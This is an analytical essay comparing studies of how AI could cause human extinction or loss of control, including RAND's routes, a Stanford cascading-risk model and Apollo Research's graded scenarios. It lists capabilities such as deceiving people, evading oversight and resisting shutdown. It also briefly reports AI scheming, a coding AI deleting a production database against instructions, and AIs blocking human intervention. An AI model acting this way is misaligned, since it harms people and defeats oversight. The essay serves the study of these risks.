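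The three cases weaken the reasoning behind the hypothesis more than the hypothesis itself. If human numbers, dispersal and adaptability were enough, they would protect people on every route, including the ones nobody studied. The cases suggest that numbers and dispersal protect people from harms that have to reach them place by place, but not from a harm that changes conditions everywhere. Dispersal works well against bombs, because each one destroys a single area. It works less well against a disease that people carry to one another, although isolated groups still have a chance. It doesn't work at all against heating of the whole planet, and people can adapt by moving towards the poles only while the poles remain habitable.

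On the third route, human resilience is no longer the obstacle, but an AI would still have to organise a huge industrial effort without anybody stopping it. How difficult that is depends on what AI systems can do and how well people monitor them, both of which can change within a few years. Vermeer notes that developers are already trying to build more autonomous AI and have observed systems with a capacity for scheming and deception. By September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) could cite recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, though it also cited an international expert report which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. A verdict from May 2025 that relies on the limits of AI therefore needs regular rechecking, and will probably become outdated sooner than one that relies on the number of warheads.

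### From "very hard" to "unlikely"

Vermeer sums up the findings by saying that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for AI to get rid of everyone. Some press accounts turned this into a probability. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* called extinction "highly unlikely". It also listed climate change with nuclear war as an unlikely route, although the team had judged extreme heating a true extinction threat. Infobae's *Extinción humana por IA, ¿realidad o mito?* (2025) described Vermeer as arguing that AI catastrophism lacks solid foundations, which is much stronger than his remark that he finds pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns.

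Something very hard to do can still be likely to happen if many well-equipped people try, which is why hundreds of people climb Mount Everest every year. To show that extinction is unlikely, and not just very hard to cause, the RAND team would have needed to estimate how many AI systems might attempt it, how capable they would be and how often they could try again. The team made no such estimate because it deliberately left out the question of whether an AI would try.

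Vermeer's policy advice depends on the unstudied routes to varying degrees. He argues against shutting down AI development because people would lose large benefits to avoid a catastrophe that is "potential but highly uncertain". Weighing those benefits against the risk requires some idea of the total risk, and studying three routes gives at most a lower bound. Someone might still reject a shutdown for other reasons, but the findings on the three routes do little to settle whether a shutdown is justified.

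His other proposals are better supported. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics. Each makes one of the studied routes harder, and all three would have some value even if AI never became a threat. However, they would protect people less against a hostile AI than against natural hazards, because an AI trying to cause extinction could respond to an obstacle on one route by looking for another, possibly one that nobody had studied.

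### Would every route need the same four capabilities?

From the three cases the team drew up a list of four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it or fail to notice what it is doing.

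Vermeer writes that an AI without all four would fail. This summarises the team's analysis of its three scenarios. If it is meant to apply to AI in general, it is another universal claim, and a single route that works with only three of the four would refute it.

Choosing cases by their outcome is acceptable in this kind of test. To learn whether extinction requires some capability, a researcher should look at routes that end in extinction and check whether any of them works without it. But the team had very few such routes. It judged that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so that case reveals little about what causing extinction would require. The list of capabilities rests mainly on the other two cases.

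The Sociable lists three requirements for pathogens and three for geoengineering, and the two lists only partly overlap.

| Capability | Pathogens | Geoengineering | When an AI might not need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective of extinction | Listed | Listed | People die as a side effect of another aim |
| Control of physical systems | Listed | Listed, as large-scale manufacturing | People do the work |
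| Operating without human maintainers | Listed | Not listed | The harm continues without further action |
| Persuasion or deception | Not listed | Listed, as concealment | People can no longer interfere |

A list that combines the requirements of different routes includes anything that at least one route needs, so it doesn't show that every route needs all four. The team may have had reasons to think that every route does, based on its longer analysis.

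Some influence over the physical world is almost a logical requirement for causing extinction, since people die only when something happens to their bodies or to what keeps them alive. It is probably also required for routes that nobody has examined. The influence could come through machines or through people. For pathogens, the team judged that an AI would need either human help or robots that can do most physical tasks. An AI that was very good at persuading people might need few machines, so the second and fourth capabilities can partly replace each other.

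Vermeer says an AI would need to operate without people because it would have to take follow-up actions after society began to collapse. That reason fits a route where scattered groups survive the first blow and have to be hunted down. It fits less well where the first act releases gases that make the whole planet uninhabitable, because the gases would stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years whether or not the AI was still running. The requirement seems to come from the pathogen case, and it should apply only to other routes that leave survivors in the same way.

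Concealment matters because people who notice an attempt will try to stop it. This reason is more general, since it applies to any route as long as people can still intervene. Axios's list of what AI would need for a different outcome, loss of human control, offers some further support. AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Both lists include concealment and access to physical systems, but only RAND's includes an objective of extinction.

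### Could it happen without anyone intending it?

The team limited its conclusion about intent to the three scenarios it examined, in which human extinction would not be plausible unless an actor deliberately sought it. Vermeer similarly writes in his article that none of "our" scenarios could happen by accident. A reader can easily overlook this limit and conclude that AI could never cause extinction by accident. The requirement that an AI have extinction as its objective in order to cause it amounts to much the same claim.

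The finding that all three routes involve intent follows partly from the question. The team asked whether an AI could succeed in an attempt to kill everyone, and an attempt is intentional by definition. One of the three routes also has "malicious" in its name.

But the team also has evidence that does not depend on the framing. It judged that people would find places to survive ordinary climate change sped up by an AI, which could happen without any plan. Its argument that the world has too few warheads to kill everybody applies equally to a war that starts with a false alarm. If a pathogen were released by accident, nobody would be trying to spread it to isolated communities. On these routes, accidents stop short of extinction because some people survive the initial harm and protect themselves, and only someone determined to pursue them would go on to kill them.

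That mechanism may not apply to slower routes. *AI could possibly end humanity*, by Broad and Metz, describes a route in which AI gradually hoards the world's economic resources and deprives people of food, housing and medicine. An AI could do this because it had another use for the resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two writers who warn of extinction through AI, expect something similar. According to a summary by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, they argue that training could produce a mind that pursues strange purposes as efficiently as possible and sees little use in keeping humans around. Human deaths would then be a by-product of its pursuit of those purposes.

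An AI could also cause human extinction deliberately without its developer intending it. Common Dreams reports that the *Lancet* commission describes AI systems that form their own subgoals and come to seek the elimination of humans as a step towards something else. Such an AI would meet RAND's first requirement even though nobody had given it that objective. Vermeer similarly thinks it plausible that a developer could unintentionally create an AI with all four capabilities.

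These alternatives are only sketches. Their proponents would have to show, step by step, how hoarding or indifference leads to the death of the last isolated community, as RAND did for its own routes. Until they do, the general claim that extinction requires intent is neither refuted nor supported, because the three cases include no slow route.

One of the study's caveats weakens the claim about accidents more directly. It notes that a collapsed society with few people would be less able to withstand the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even when a viable population survives. If an AI accidentally caused a disaster that left 50,000 people alive, and a large eruption killed them a century later, humanity would have gone extinct without anyone intending it. Under the study's strict definition of success, the AI disaster would still count as a failed route, even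 though it made the eruption fatal.

The study also judged each route separately, though the authors think a capable adversary would realistically use several methods together, so that no single method would have to kill everyone. The three routes can be combined in four ways, as three pairs or all at once, and the separate verdicts don't show whether any of these combinations could cause extinction. Nuclear weapons, which the team judged insufficient alone, could still contribute to extinction if another cause had already killed most people.

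### The objection that the study left out loss of control

A month after the study appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025), a Dutch non-profit, criticised its choice of routes in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The Observatory said the researchers had given no reason why a future, advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. In its view, they had tried to predict what a mind far cleverer than their own would do.

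This objection has force against anyone who uses the study to reassure people, because the completeness of the list matters only when someone infers safety from the failure of the three routes. It has much less force against the team's attempt to refute the hypothesis. One workable route would refute it whether or not a superintelligent AI would prefer that route, so the team did not have to predict what an AI would choose.

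The Observatory's other main complaint was that the team had looked for ways to kill everybody directly, while those who take power by force seldom kill all their subjects. Its example is the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people, after which a country of 9 million surrendered. An AI might likewise need to defeat only a small part of humanity to gain control, and it could also manipulate people's beliefs or hire people. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory therefore argued that the threshold for extinction is much lower than the team assumed.

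The comparison with Rotterdam illustrates that a conqueror can gain control without killing most people, although the bombing was part of a wider invasion and an army stood ready to occupy the country. It does not show that extinction follows from control, and the Observatory adds the condition "if desired". That leaves open why an AI that already ruled the world would want to kill everyone, and RAND had set questions of motive aside.

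One reader on the forum LessWrong, where the critique also appeared, replied that the Observatory should have started by naming a specific strategy that RAND had missed, since even a very intelligent AI would have only a limited set of tools. The reader also thought that loss of control would not make it any easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, and that the Observatory was judging RAND by a standard the study had not set, since RAND had deliberately limited its scope to techniques capable of causing extinction. The reader did agree with the Observatory that RAND had probably overestimated how much further robots would need to develop before an AI could use them.

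RAND's study concluded that control over people makes it easier to kill everybody. Whoever has that control can order one part of the population to kill another, or have a few people build weapons under a false pretext. An AI would not need to hurry, because it could keep its control for billions of years.

Both sides are partly right, because only some of the obstacles behind the team's verdicts depend on human resistance. Loss of control would not add warheads to today's stockpile, so the reader's reply holds on that point. But an AI in control of industry could have more warheads built, and Geist thought a sufficient arsenal possible. Loss of control would also remove the obstacles that do depend on human resistance, such as safeguards in command systems, the monitoring of factories and communities' ability to shut themselves off. The team's findings about how many people a given arsenal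 can kill would still apply, but its findings about how people would respond may not.

Vermeer confirms in an article that the team deliberately limited its study to complete extinction. This explains why it left out disasters with survivors, but not why it left out loss of control, which the Observatory presents as a route to extinction. RAND's three routes are physical means of killing, whereas loss of control is a condition under which an AI could use any of them. Loss of control has no obvious place in a list of such means, so a team that starts with one can easily miss it without deciding to exclude it.

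The team's method may also have favoured routes whose effects it could calculate. Researchers can count warheads, survivors and tonnes of gas. The Observatory concedes that number-crunching would do little to prove or disprove a scenario in which an AI takes control by manipulating beliefs. The Los Angeles Times reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety concerns, wrote in September 2026 that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. Such scenarios have little chance of counting against a hypothesis about what anyone can "conclusively" describe. Their vagueness is a fair reason to doubt them, and people who believe in them ought to make them more precise. But a scenario that is hard to calculate can still be dangerous, and a team that studies only what it can calculate will not find out how often such scenarios are.

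## A Stanford model built on five extinction stories

RAND's team judged each route separately, although it expected a capable adversary to combine several. Undheim and Ahmad (2024), two researchers at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, studied combinations. In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, they asked how many serious hazards would have to coincide to put the world on a path towards human extinction. They converted five disaster stories set between 2025 and 2075 into growth rates and made some of them happen together. According to their abstract, the world would recover from a single catastrophe within 25 years, but three to five at once, with a modest interaction between them, would lead towards extinction.

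### Why these five stories

The five scenarios are a climate cataclysm, a third world war, a long boom that ends in collapse, a runaway AI, and a leak of synthetic compounds from a biology laboratory. Undheim and Ahmad chose them after preliminary research as the most relevant extinction scenarios. They say the five reflect what experts and the public commonly assume are the most significant known risks. The article does not list any rejected candidates.

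This is selection by reputation, as in RAND's study, but the authors also built each story around one main disruptive force, such as governance, technology, ecology or the economy, which brings the set closer to a diverse sample. Even so, new technology drives three of the five (AI, synthetic biology and the fusion power behind the boom). People cause all five, and none starts with an eruption or an asteroid. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the most discussed extinction risks, also covers hazards broadly unrelated to human activity, and the International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) includes geological hazards.

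Undheim makes a case for familiar scenarios in a separate article, *In search of better methods for the longitudinal assessment of tech-derived X-risks* (2024). He compared five long-running planning projects, including Shell's scenarios and those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and identified three good practices: building narratives on strong data, keeping to plausible scenarios rather than wild cards, and planning how to engage the audience. Familiar scenarios help with all three because they come with data and a literature, and officials will probably take a war more seriously than a hazard they have never heard of.

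The argument is weaker for extinction than for energy planning, because people judge plausibility by what they have already seen, and nobody has seen humans go extinct. It also supports the choice of a general threat, such as AI, better than it supports the details of the scenario. Many people worry about AI, but few would recognise the model's version, in which a governing class of AI-human cyborgs has IQs above 250 by 2070.

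In *Scenarios 2075*, Undheim (2023) reports that a survey of 145 experts confirmed the relevance of five factors behind the stories: technology, governance, business, social dynamics and the environment. The survey is weak support for the stories themselves, because the questionnaire included a summary of each one, which may have steered the answers, and because the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Stanford Cascading Risk Study* invited activists, students and executives as well as scientists. The respondents did not consider 2075 a relevant time frame for human extinction, though they were strongly concerned about 2225 and beyond. Undheim also found support for considering a wider set of factors, since even mid-range risks may become systemic.

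Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability between the five scenarios most prominent in earlier discussions and an "other scenarios" option. The 75 respondents gave "other scenarios" 25 per cent on average, against 15 to 18 per cent for each of the five, so by their estimates the prominent scenarios covered only about three-quarters of the risk. Most of the alternatives they described had no public write-up. The respondents had little confidence in their answers, and the figure applies only to AI, but it is a reason not to assume that a set of prominent scenarios is nearly complete.

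### Turning stories into growth rates

Undheim and Ahmad first identified one or two key events in each story, such as a drought that destroys half of the world's food production in 2055. They chose 19 published indicators, including economic output (GDP), trade, military spending, the number of transistors on a chip and the share of adults who are obese. They had wanted 64 but dropped the rest because the data were poor or the indicators overlapped. They used past data on each indicator to project a growth rate to 2075. GDP, for example, had grown by 3.5 per cent a year since 1961.

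Next they expressed the events as changes in these growth rates. A high shock changes the rate by 50 per cent, a medium one by 30 per cent and a low one by at most 10 per cent. In most cases a negative shock slows growth without reversing it. At 3.5 per cent a year, GDP would grow to about 2.4 times its starting level in 25 years. A high negative shock lasting all 25 years would cut the rate to 1.75 per cent, but GDP would still end 54 per cent above its starting level.

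| Story | Main events | GDP when the story happens alone |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and collapse | Fusion power feeds a boom from 2030 to 2050, then a severe depression begins | Falls, and quite likely recovers by 2075 |
| Climate cataclysm | Temperatures rise by up to 4°C, and drought halves food production in 2055 | Falls drastically, but recovers by 2075 |
| Runaway AI | AI systems allied with elites take over institutions | Rises steeply |
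| Synthetic biology | Two laboratory leaks harm drinking water and photosynthesis | Stays at or above its normal path |
| World war | A war in 2055 leads to nuclear winter and mass starvation | Drops 80 per cent below its 2025 level by 2070, and barely regains that level by 2075 |

GDP never falls in two of the five runs, although Undheim and Ahmad present both stories as extinction scenarios. For synthetic biology, they exempted the economic indicators from the negative shock. They concede that an extinction story can turn out neutral or even positive "when looking purely at the economic logic".

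The researchers drew on the Great Depression to model a disaster's effects, which they assumed last about a decade and are worst in the first five to seven years. A crash in 2050 that follows this pattern is over by about 2060, so recovery by 2075 follows almost directly from the assumption. The war run is harder to believe. If GDP stands at a fifth of its 2025 level in 2070, it has to grow by about 38 per cent a year to regain that level by 2075, while governments are collapsing across the industrialised world. Even then, the economy would be smaller than it was just before the war.

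### What changes when the stories coincide

Undheim and Ahmad published four combined runs:

- runaway AI with synthetic biology;
- climate cataclysm with runaway AI;
- growth and collapse with climate cataclysm and a crisis of governance;
- a "monster scenario" in which all five stories happen.

For these runs they changed the rules so that growth turns negative across the board instead of slowing, with very little rebound before 2075. In the monster scenario they also multiplied the downward effect by 1.1 to 1.3, which is apparently the "modest interaction" mentioned in the abstract. None of the four runs shows a clear recovery.

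The change from growth to decline matters far more than the multiplier. Suppose GDP starts at 100 and grows by 1.75 per cent a year. After 25 years, it reaches 154. If it instead shrinks by 2 per cent a year (an invented figure), it ends at 60. If it shrinks 1.3 times as fast, it ends at 52.

The contrast between one catastrophe and several is therefore largely an input to the model. The authors assumed that a single catastrophe slows growth and then passes, while combined catastrophes reverse growth and hardly pass. The runs do not test this assumption, though it may well be right. A country that has lost its harvest, trading partners and government will probably recover more slowly than one that has lost only its harvest.

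The number of catastrophes needed for severe effects depends on similar choices, and Undheim and Ahmad give three different figures for it. It was five to seven when they assumed that two coinciding catastrophes simply doubled the damage. They put it at three to five in the abstract and at two or more in the conclusion. Since there are only five stories, a count of six or seven must include separate hazards within a story.

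Simple arithmetic with invented figures and unnamed catastrophes gives a similar spread. Suppose the world cannot recover once total damage reaches 100 points, and when catastrophes interact, each one after the first raises the total by 30 per cent. Three catastrophes of 20 points each add up to 60, and two increases of 30 per cent bring the total to about 101.

| Damage from each catastrophe alone | Number needed without interaction | Number needed with interaction |
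|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 | 5 |
| 20 points | 5 | 3 |
| 40 points | 3 | 2 |

The answer ranges from two to ten, depending on the size of the shocks and the strength of the interaction. Nobody can measure either one for catastrophes that have never happened.

### How the choice of five enters the result

Five stories can be combined in 26 ways (ten pairs, ten triples, five sets of four and one set of all five). If the order matters, as Undheim and Ahmad expect for some effects, there are 320 sequences. None of their published runs combines exactly three or four stories, although one adds a governance crisis to a pair. The world war appears only in the monster scenario.

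The pairs also contain more than two catastrophes. The narrative for AI with synthetic biology includes warming, extreme weather and a collapse of biodiversity. The climate story on its own includes famine, war and disease. Dividing the same events into different stories would change the count, just as splitting nuclear war into eleven versions changed the share of dangerous scenarios in the earlier example.

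The authors describe no separate interaction strength for each pair of stories. If they replaced the synthetic biology story with a supervolcano and kept the rules for combined runs, growth would still turn negative and hardly rebound. The broad result would probably hold with a different five stories, but only because the rules leave out most of the differences that make the choice important.

In reality those differences could be large. *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*, from ALLFED, an organisation that works on feeding people after catastrophes, gives the example of an extreme solar storm, which could cause widespread temporary power cuts. A power cut would make a pandemic worse by closing hospitals, but it might stop a runaway AI. In Undheim and Ahmad's narrative for climate and AI, AI progress similarly stalls for a time when economies run out of clean power. Other researchers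 have picked different combinations. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's conference proceedings, *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades*, include Undheim's survey and a paper by Florian Ulrich Jehn on nuclear winter combined with overstepped planetary boundaries, which are limits on how much people can safely disturb the environment. None of the four published runs isolates that pair.

The length of the list also affects how likely it is that several stories happen together. Undheim and Ahmad give no probabilities, since they were modelling if-then conditions and not trying to predict the future. Suppose that each story has a 5 per cent chance of happening within the fifty years, independently of the others. With five stories on the list, the chance that at least three happen is about 0.12 per cent. With ten, it is about 1.2 per cent. So even if three is the right threshold, a short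 list understates the chance of reaching it. These five stories are probably not independent, though. They all result from human activity and may share causes, such as weak governments, which makes them more likely to happen together than a war and an asteroid impact.

A list of large catastrophes also omits combinations of small ones. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an "accumulative" risk, in which AI causes local disruptions that gradually weaken institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. Civilisation could collapse this way without any catastrophe as large as those in the five stories.

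### What the number can mean beyond these five

Undheim and Ahmad acknowledge many of the model's limits. They measured every force by its effect on economic growth, did not model deaths, and did not trace how one event leads to the next. They called their five scenarios "relatively obvious" and expected to amend or replace them. They also suggest that later researchers use ten, a hundred or a thousand times as many indicators.

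They think a fuller simulation would show far worse outcomes, because its many interactions would produce chaotic effects and further cascades. They also accept that their model may be dangerously conservative, since it uses only historical patterns of decline and recovery and has no "doomsday" factor. But they point out that governments helped bring about those recoveries and could intervene again. The combined runs show almost no rebound, which makes the results look worse, so it is unclear whether the model is too optimistic or too pessimistic overall.

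The "path towards extinction" in their results is a steep decline like those of past civilisations, and they state that even the monster scenario does not lead immediately to extinction. In that scenario's narrative, scattered indigenous communities survive relatively unscathed. RAND's definition of extinction requires everyone to die, so all five catastrophes together would not meet it.

Researchers can also model combinations without starting from a few stories. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 summary* (2025) describes a model with about 4 million possible outcomes, more than 3 million of which drift towards a single stable state, or "attractor". The modellers also found a small but very stable state with strong democracy, technological innovation and declining environmental damage. Combining five disasters would not reveal this state. The modellers still had to choose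 the model's variables, so the problem of selection remains, but at an earlier stage.

The mechanism is the more general part of Undheim and Ahmad's study. People who haven't recovered from one disaster have fewer reserves when a second arrives, and the damage may last longer. This should apply to an asteroid and a war as much as to a drought and a laboratory leak, provided that the first disaster uses up something people need in the second.

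The figure of three to five has no such general basis. To test it, researchers could draw many sets of five scenarios from a longer list and estimate the interactions from smaller disasters that have coincided, such as the industrial accidents that Hurricane Harvey triggered in Texas. If most sets gave a threshold of three to five over a reasonable range of shock sizes, the figure would be evidence about catastrophes in general.

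## Twelve loss-of-control scenarios taken from the literature

The RAND and Stanford researchers studied threats they already considered prominent. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, took the scenarios in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) from other people's writing. Its researchers reviewed 130 works, kept twelve scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, and used them to develop three grades of loss of control.

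The team wanted grades because official definitions differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment, requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In one recent case, a coding AI deleted a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. That arguably meets the first definition but not the second. The team eventually reserved "loss of control" for events that do great damage and are difficult or impossible to contain. It did so only after choosing its scenarios, so the choice relied on broader definitions.

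### How 130 works became twelve scenarios

The team looked for works on the implications of future AI progress that covered a range of threats, risk assessments and capabilities that could undermine human control. It added some works cited in relevant passages. It lists all 130, but does not say how it searched or how many others it considered. This is purposive selection, but the rule is too loose for another team to expect the same list if it followed it.

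The researchers then applied three filters. First, a passage had to explain in detail how its outcome came about, either as a story or a closely reasoned argument. One passage that qualified was Leonard Dung's five-premise argument that AI will probably lead to human extinction by 2100. Second, the passage had to fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, taken from the two documents above, an American bill and an international statement of research priorities. Forty scenarios passed the first two filters.

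The last filter was concreteness, which twelve scenarios passed. A scenario counted as concrete if the researchers could estimate the economic cost of its outcome, either by matching it to a published estimate or by making a rough calculation. The test did not measure how detailed a scenario was, so even a richly detailed story fails if nobody can estimate the cost of its outcome. A passage in which humanity "simply perishes" qualifies because there are published estimates of the cost of extinction.

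Four of the twelve scenarios end in extinction, the largest category. The others are two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, a military conflict, a cyber theft, an economic collapse and a case of mass manipulation. The authors acknowledge that extinction may be overrepresented because the harm it would cause is easy to calculate. The twelve passages come from eight works, two of which supplied three passages each, so they are not twelve independent views of what could go wrong.

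### Placing a blackout on the graph

Apollo Research plotted the scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI from doing more damage and halting the process it has already started.

The researchers used economic cost as a proxy for both severity and persistence. The argument for severity is that worse disasters generally cost more. For persistence, they argued that harm accumulates for longer when it takes longer to stop, and cited evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions do more economic damage.

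One of the infrastructure scenarios illustrates the procedure. Electricity companies hand over much of the grid to AI systems that turn out to be pursuing the wrong target. The systems impose increasingly long blackouts to balance the grid, and by 2028 some of them block all human intervention. Governments eventually remove AI from critical infrastructure. The scenario passes the first two filters because it explains its outcome step by step and because people in it lose the ability to direct the systems.

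The story gives no figure for the damage, so the team assumed that 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States would go unmet for three months, or about 82 million to 246 million megawatt-hours. They multiplied the lower figure by $10,000 and the higher by $15,000, the low and high estimates of what customers lose for each undelivered megawatt-hour. The results are $0.82 trillion and $3.69 trillion, with a midpoint of $2.26 trillion. (The report prints the lower result as $0.82 billion, but the midpoint uses the correct figure.) The calculation leaves out the unrest in the story and China's threat to intervene.

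The team converted costs into positions on a logarithmic scale on which one dollar is 0 and $550 trillion is 100:

position = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The formula gives about 84 for the blackout. Because the same cost is the proxy for both severity and persistence, the scenario scores 84 on both. The table shows the scores for all twelve scenarios.

| Outcome | Estimated cost | Position on both axes | Grade |
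|---|---|---|---|
| An AI copies itself and steals billions of dollars | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion | 66 | Bounded |
| Blackouts | $2.26 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
| Conflict between the United States and China | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
| A security AI paralyses hospitals, ports and banks | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
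| Terrorists release biological weapons with an AI's help | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| Decades of economic dislocation | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
| An AI releases a lethal virus | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

All the points lie on the diagonal, whatever the scenarios are like, so the graph contains no more information than the costs plotted on a single line. The researchers concede that severity and persistence are not always equivalent, but believe that they nearly are for these twelve scenarios. They had little choice, since the source texts rarely discuss persistence in detail.

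### What happened to slow and diffuse harms

The scenarios include some harms that build up gradually or have no clear end, although requiring outcomes to have a price could exclude such harms. Over years, the email assistant makes people more anxious about writing to one another and quicker to take offence, and the economic dislocation lasts for decades.

But the pricing made both scenarios look smaller. In the email story, a large fraction of the population becomes anxious and many people end up excessively distrustful. The team assumed that anxiety disorders would rise by one percentage point, and only among American adults, which adds 2.74 million people at $2,305 each in annual medical costs. The estimate covers a single year and assigns no cost to the distrust, which is arguably the main harm. For the economic dislocation, the team used the fall in world output during the first three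 years of the Great Depression, about 15 per cent, although the story describes decades of hardship. The team calls both estimates conservative.

Other slow harms are missing from the twelve. The 130 works include one on gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society step by step, and Kasirzadeh's paper on accumulative risk, the slow weakening of institutions, but neither supplied a scenario. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which contains five scenarios of how the transition to advanced AI could unfold, also supplied none.

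An earlier filter, rather than the concreteness filter, may have excluded these works. The researchers do not identify the 28 loss-of-control scenarios they could not price, but they say that for some of them the uncertainty was too large for a meaningful estimate, as one would expect when people lose control without an obvious disaster. Output might even grow while people lost their say over how to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on the subject describes loss of control as likely to happen gradually at first, so a filter that favours dramatic endings may remove some of the likelier scenarios.

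### Do twelve points support three grades?

The three grades are:

- **Deviation:** an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain, such as the deleted database.
- **Bounded loss of control:** an event that causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control:** an event that is as severe as possible and permanent, such as human extinction.

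Apollo Research says it inferred from the exercise that loss of control is a spectrum that can cluster into three distinct bands. But none of the twelve scenarios falls in the lowest band. The four extinction scenarios share one estimate, so they form a single point at the top, and the other eight are spread over the middle.

The widest gap in the data is inside the middle grade, between the email assistant at $6.3 billion and the blackouts at $2.26 trillion, a factor of more than 350. A researcher who drew grade boundaries at the largest gaps would probably put one there. The lethal virus and extinction are in different grades but differ by a factor of only about 4.5, which is also roughly the factor between the low and high estimates for the blackout scenario.

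The boundaries come from outside the data. The lower one is based on a 2011 assessment by the American government, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion. Adjusted for inflation, this is about $1.4 billion, or 62 on the scale. The same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. With that figure, the boundary would be at about 55, and all twelve scenarios would keep their grades. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe. The team found no numerical definition for it, so they drew the line for illustration.

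Adding scenarios would therefore not move either boundary unless the researchers changed their reasons for drawing it, but it could change what they say about the literature. They report that most concrete scenarios are bounded, because eight of their twelve are. This is a claim about frequency, so it is open to the error that Meng's identity describes. If the researchers could also grade the 28 scenarios they left out, and none was a mere deviation, the bounded share of all forty could be anywhere from 20 to 90 per cent.

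The team's argument depends more on the empty bottom band. No scenario fell below $1.4 billion, so the team inferred that researchers do not use "loss of control" for minor events, and it used this to argue against reading the European code so broadly. But the team had looked for works about future AI progress, whose writers have little reason to describe a deleted database at length. The team also notes that most of the works never mention loss of control. It applied the label itself, so the twelve scenarios are weak evidence of how anybody else uses it.

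Later work shows that usage varies. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) defines loss of control as an unauthorised action by an AI agent that has an observable external effect and that no safeguard interrupts. The definition sets no minimum size, so the deleted database would count. This suits the purpose of identifying failures from records of what an agent did. A government planning for national emergencies has good reason to use a higher threshold.

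### Defending the grades without the graph

The strict grade doesn't need a graph, because extinction leaves nobody to regain control, whereas even the worst bounded event leaves somebody. There is also a political argument for the distinction. One country could cause a permanent, worldwide loss of control, so every country has an interest in preventing it anywhere.

A similar argument supports the lower boundary. The European code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread through the chain of businesses that use a model. A deleted database hardly meets that standard. This is a better argument for excluding small failures than the empty part of the graph, because it depends on the purpose of the code and would still hold if researchers found a hundred scenarios about small failures. It does not produce a figure of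 $1.4 billion, though, and Apollo Research describes its taxonomy as approximate rather than numerically sharp.

The conceptual definitions have to deal with events that do great damage but are easy to contain, and with the reverse. If an AI trading system destroyed a trillion dollars in an afternoon and its operators then easily switched it off, the damage would be too great for a deviation, but the event would not be difficult to contain, as the bounded grade requires. An AI that nobody could ever remove from the internet, but that did almost nothing there, would also be hard to place, because it would persist without doing much damage. If the team had real measurements of persistence, it would have to decide how to combine them with the measure of damage. It lists such cases as a subject for future research, along with ways of measuring disempowerment that does not end in extinction. It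 also suggests replacing economic cost with measures of health or wellbeing.

The grades depend on how a scenario ends, so they are less useful while an event is still unfolding. Two of the twelve passages appear to be the better and worse endings of one story by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, about an automated "production web" that people struggle to stop. In the first, people organise a shutdown and suffer decades of hardship, which the team graded as bounded. In the second, they die before they can mount a defence, which the team graded as strict. An official watching the story begin could not tell which grade applied. The team accepts that events can escalate from one grade to another, that the moment when people lose control may be hard to identify, and that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

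Other researchers have built classifications without filtering published stories. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) mentions taxonomies of AI risk based on reported incidents, which would be a more natural source for the deviation grade. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) started from the ways people and software control a system. Its researchers had a language model generate about 250 scenarios in which that control fails, and had another instance of the model group them into about 30 types. In one type, an overseer stops checking an AI's output because it has been reliable in the past. An economic filter would miss this type unless the story had a costly ending. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels based on observed behaviour. At Level 0, nobody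 has seen any sign of loss of control in research, testing or everyday use, so an official could move to a higher level before there was any damage to price.

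## A United Nations shortlist of ten hazards out of 302

A United Nations project started with a public catalogue of 302 hazards and reduced it to ten, so anyone can see what it left out. The RAND, Stanford and Apollo teams did not publish the scenarios they rejected. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) published the result of the UN project in 2023 as *Hazards with Escalation Potential*. Maxime Stauffer wrote it with six co-authors, including researchers from UNDRR and the International Science Council, the two bodies that produced the catalogue.

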